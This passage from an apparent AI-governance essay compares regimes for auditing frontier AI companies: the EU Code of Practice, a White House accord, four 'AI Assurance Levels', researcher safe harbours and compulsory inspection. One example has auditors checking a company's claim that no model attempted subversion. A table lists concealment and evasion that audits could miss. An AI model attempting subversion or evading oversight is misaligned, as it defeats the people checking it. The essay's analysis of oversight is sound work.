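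In other respects the code improves on current practice. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. METR had half that time for Claude Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic may not have been relying on that assessment to comply with the code. Once a model is on the market, companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. There is no published limit on how long OpenAI can delay publication by its assessors.

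The company still picks the evaluator, so the definition of independence matters a great deal. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on this question, tentatively planned for 15 July, to inform standards for evaluators that companies hire themselves. If the standards cover only past contracts and shareholdings, they won't address an evaluator's hope of being hired again. A limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one company would help more.

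### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved.

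Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Each company chooses its own, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their controls. They therefore have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably use.

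The accord could still do some good, because a company that has never let in an outside evaluator will now have to find one or openly break its word. But the company could keep every commitment the White House has announced and still hire a friendly firm, show it very little and publish nothing.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish shallow audits from serious ones. The levels depend on how much an auditor can verify without taking the company's word for it.

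| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Safety documents, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
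| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, with short-notice inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think AAL-4 is feasible yet and describe AAL-3 as very difficult at best. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

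Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI in 2026 are closest to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic that year looks more like AAL-2, and in some ways goes further. But an AAL-3 auditor may examine any area of concern, whereas Anthropic stopped METR partway through checking how the company divided its computing power.

The independence requirements are also stricter at higher levels. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must provide the money, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly.

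They would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. A refusal would then hurt the company more than it does when auditors only list the requests it declined. Under this rule, if OpenAI refused to show Apollo its records of internal use, Apollo would report that OpenAI had failed to support its claim that no model had attempted subversion, instead of just recording that it could not assess the claim.

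However, the proposal does not force companies to accept an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect the first pressure to come from customers, investors and insurers. They want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and they discuss a general legal duty without settling on one. They also recommend a government-backed nonprofit, like the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States, to set standards and revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

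Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, and their employers would gain work if governments adopted its proposals. That is a reason to check the cost estimates and accreditation rules carefully, because established evaluators could benefit from rules that keep out newcomers. Their interest does not undermine the distinction between the levels, which readers can apply for themselves.

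### Protection for researchers who test without permission

When researchers test a company's public products uninvited, the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that researchers who follow certain rules will not face these consequences.

Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against hacking. Companies could still sue, and the policy did not clearly cover someone testing whether a chatbot would give dangerous advice.

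Brundage and colleagues want researchers to be protected from lawsuits and account bans. To qualify, researchers would have to disclose problems responsibly, avoid stealing or misusing sensitive information, and show that they had met these conditions if a dispute arose. The conditions are necessary because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. But even a cautious researcher can't be certain of protection until the dispute is over. A company could reduce this uncertainty by registering researchers in advance, provided that someone outside the company heard appeals from those it turned down.

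Embedded evaluators need legal protection too. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor with little money might avoid the riskiest models for fear of being sued over an honest but damaging report. Betty Dong's team withdrew its article on thyroid drugs under that kind of threat. But Brundage and colleagues also warn against protecting auditors so broadly that nobody is liable when an audited system causes harm.

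A safe harbour is cheap, and companies could offer one tomorrow. It would do nothing to reveal unreleased models, training records or internal decisions.

### How compulsory access compares with consent

Law can give an inspector deeper access than most companies will offer, but a list of powers can omit something useful. The European rules, for example, cover model weights, which METR may rarely need at Anthropic, but not the interviews that METR found useful there. A general right to see anything relevant, with a judge to settle disputes, would be better than a list.

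Consent is usually faster than a lawsuit, as Minneapolis shows. A standing inspectorate avoids most of that delay because it has its powers before anything goes wrong. The Commission also has standing powers, but it must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner and keep a model off the market, which no embedded evaluator can do.

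Compulsion may make people less candid. Staff who know that an answer could lead to a fine will want a lawyer in the room, and managers may hand over only what the law requires. Nobody seems to have compared the same police force under both kinds of access, so the size of this effect is hard to know. Companies under voluntary arrangements also withhold information, and a law can protect employees who talk. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel that allows anonymous reports.

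Governments struggle to hire AI experts because AI companies pay so much more. The same drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired leading researchers through higher pay and fast recruitment even though it had no regulation to enforce. A regulator can also appoint outside specialists, but it then draws on the same small pool as the companies.

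Both systems carry political risk, since a company can end voluntary access when its interests change and a government can stop using its powers when its policies change. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, so it may hesitate to open a case against one of them. Powers held by several governments, or by a court, are harder to abandon, which is why Minnesota's agreement with Minneapolis survived.

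| Measure | Failure of voluntary embedding that it would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed monitor | The company can end the work after a bad report | Nothing happens until someone brings a case |
| Standing inspectorate | Weak companies stay out; the company controls redactions | Ministers can influence what inspectors examine |
| European Commission's evaluation powers | The company refuses access to a model or its code | Staff may not talk; the public may not see the result |
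| EU Code of Practice | Tests are too short; publication waits indefinitely | The company chooses the evaluator |
| White House Accord | Some companies have no outside evaluator | The company chooses the auditor, and no law enforces the pledge |
| Brundage and colleagues' levels and oversight body | Readers can't tell a shallow audit from a deep one | Companies can decline unless customers or the law insist |
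| Safe harbour | Companies can punish uninvited testers | Internal models and records stay hidden |

Existing evaluators could still do the work under compulsory access. The Commission can keep a standing list of outside experts, so it could in principle appoint METR to examine a company that had just expelled METR. A company that knew this would gain less from expelling an evaluator. But METR would then be working under the Commission's confidentiality rules, and unless those rules came with a duty to publish, the public might learn less from the compulsory evaluation than from the earlier voluntary one.
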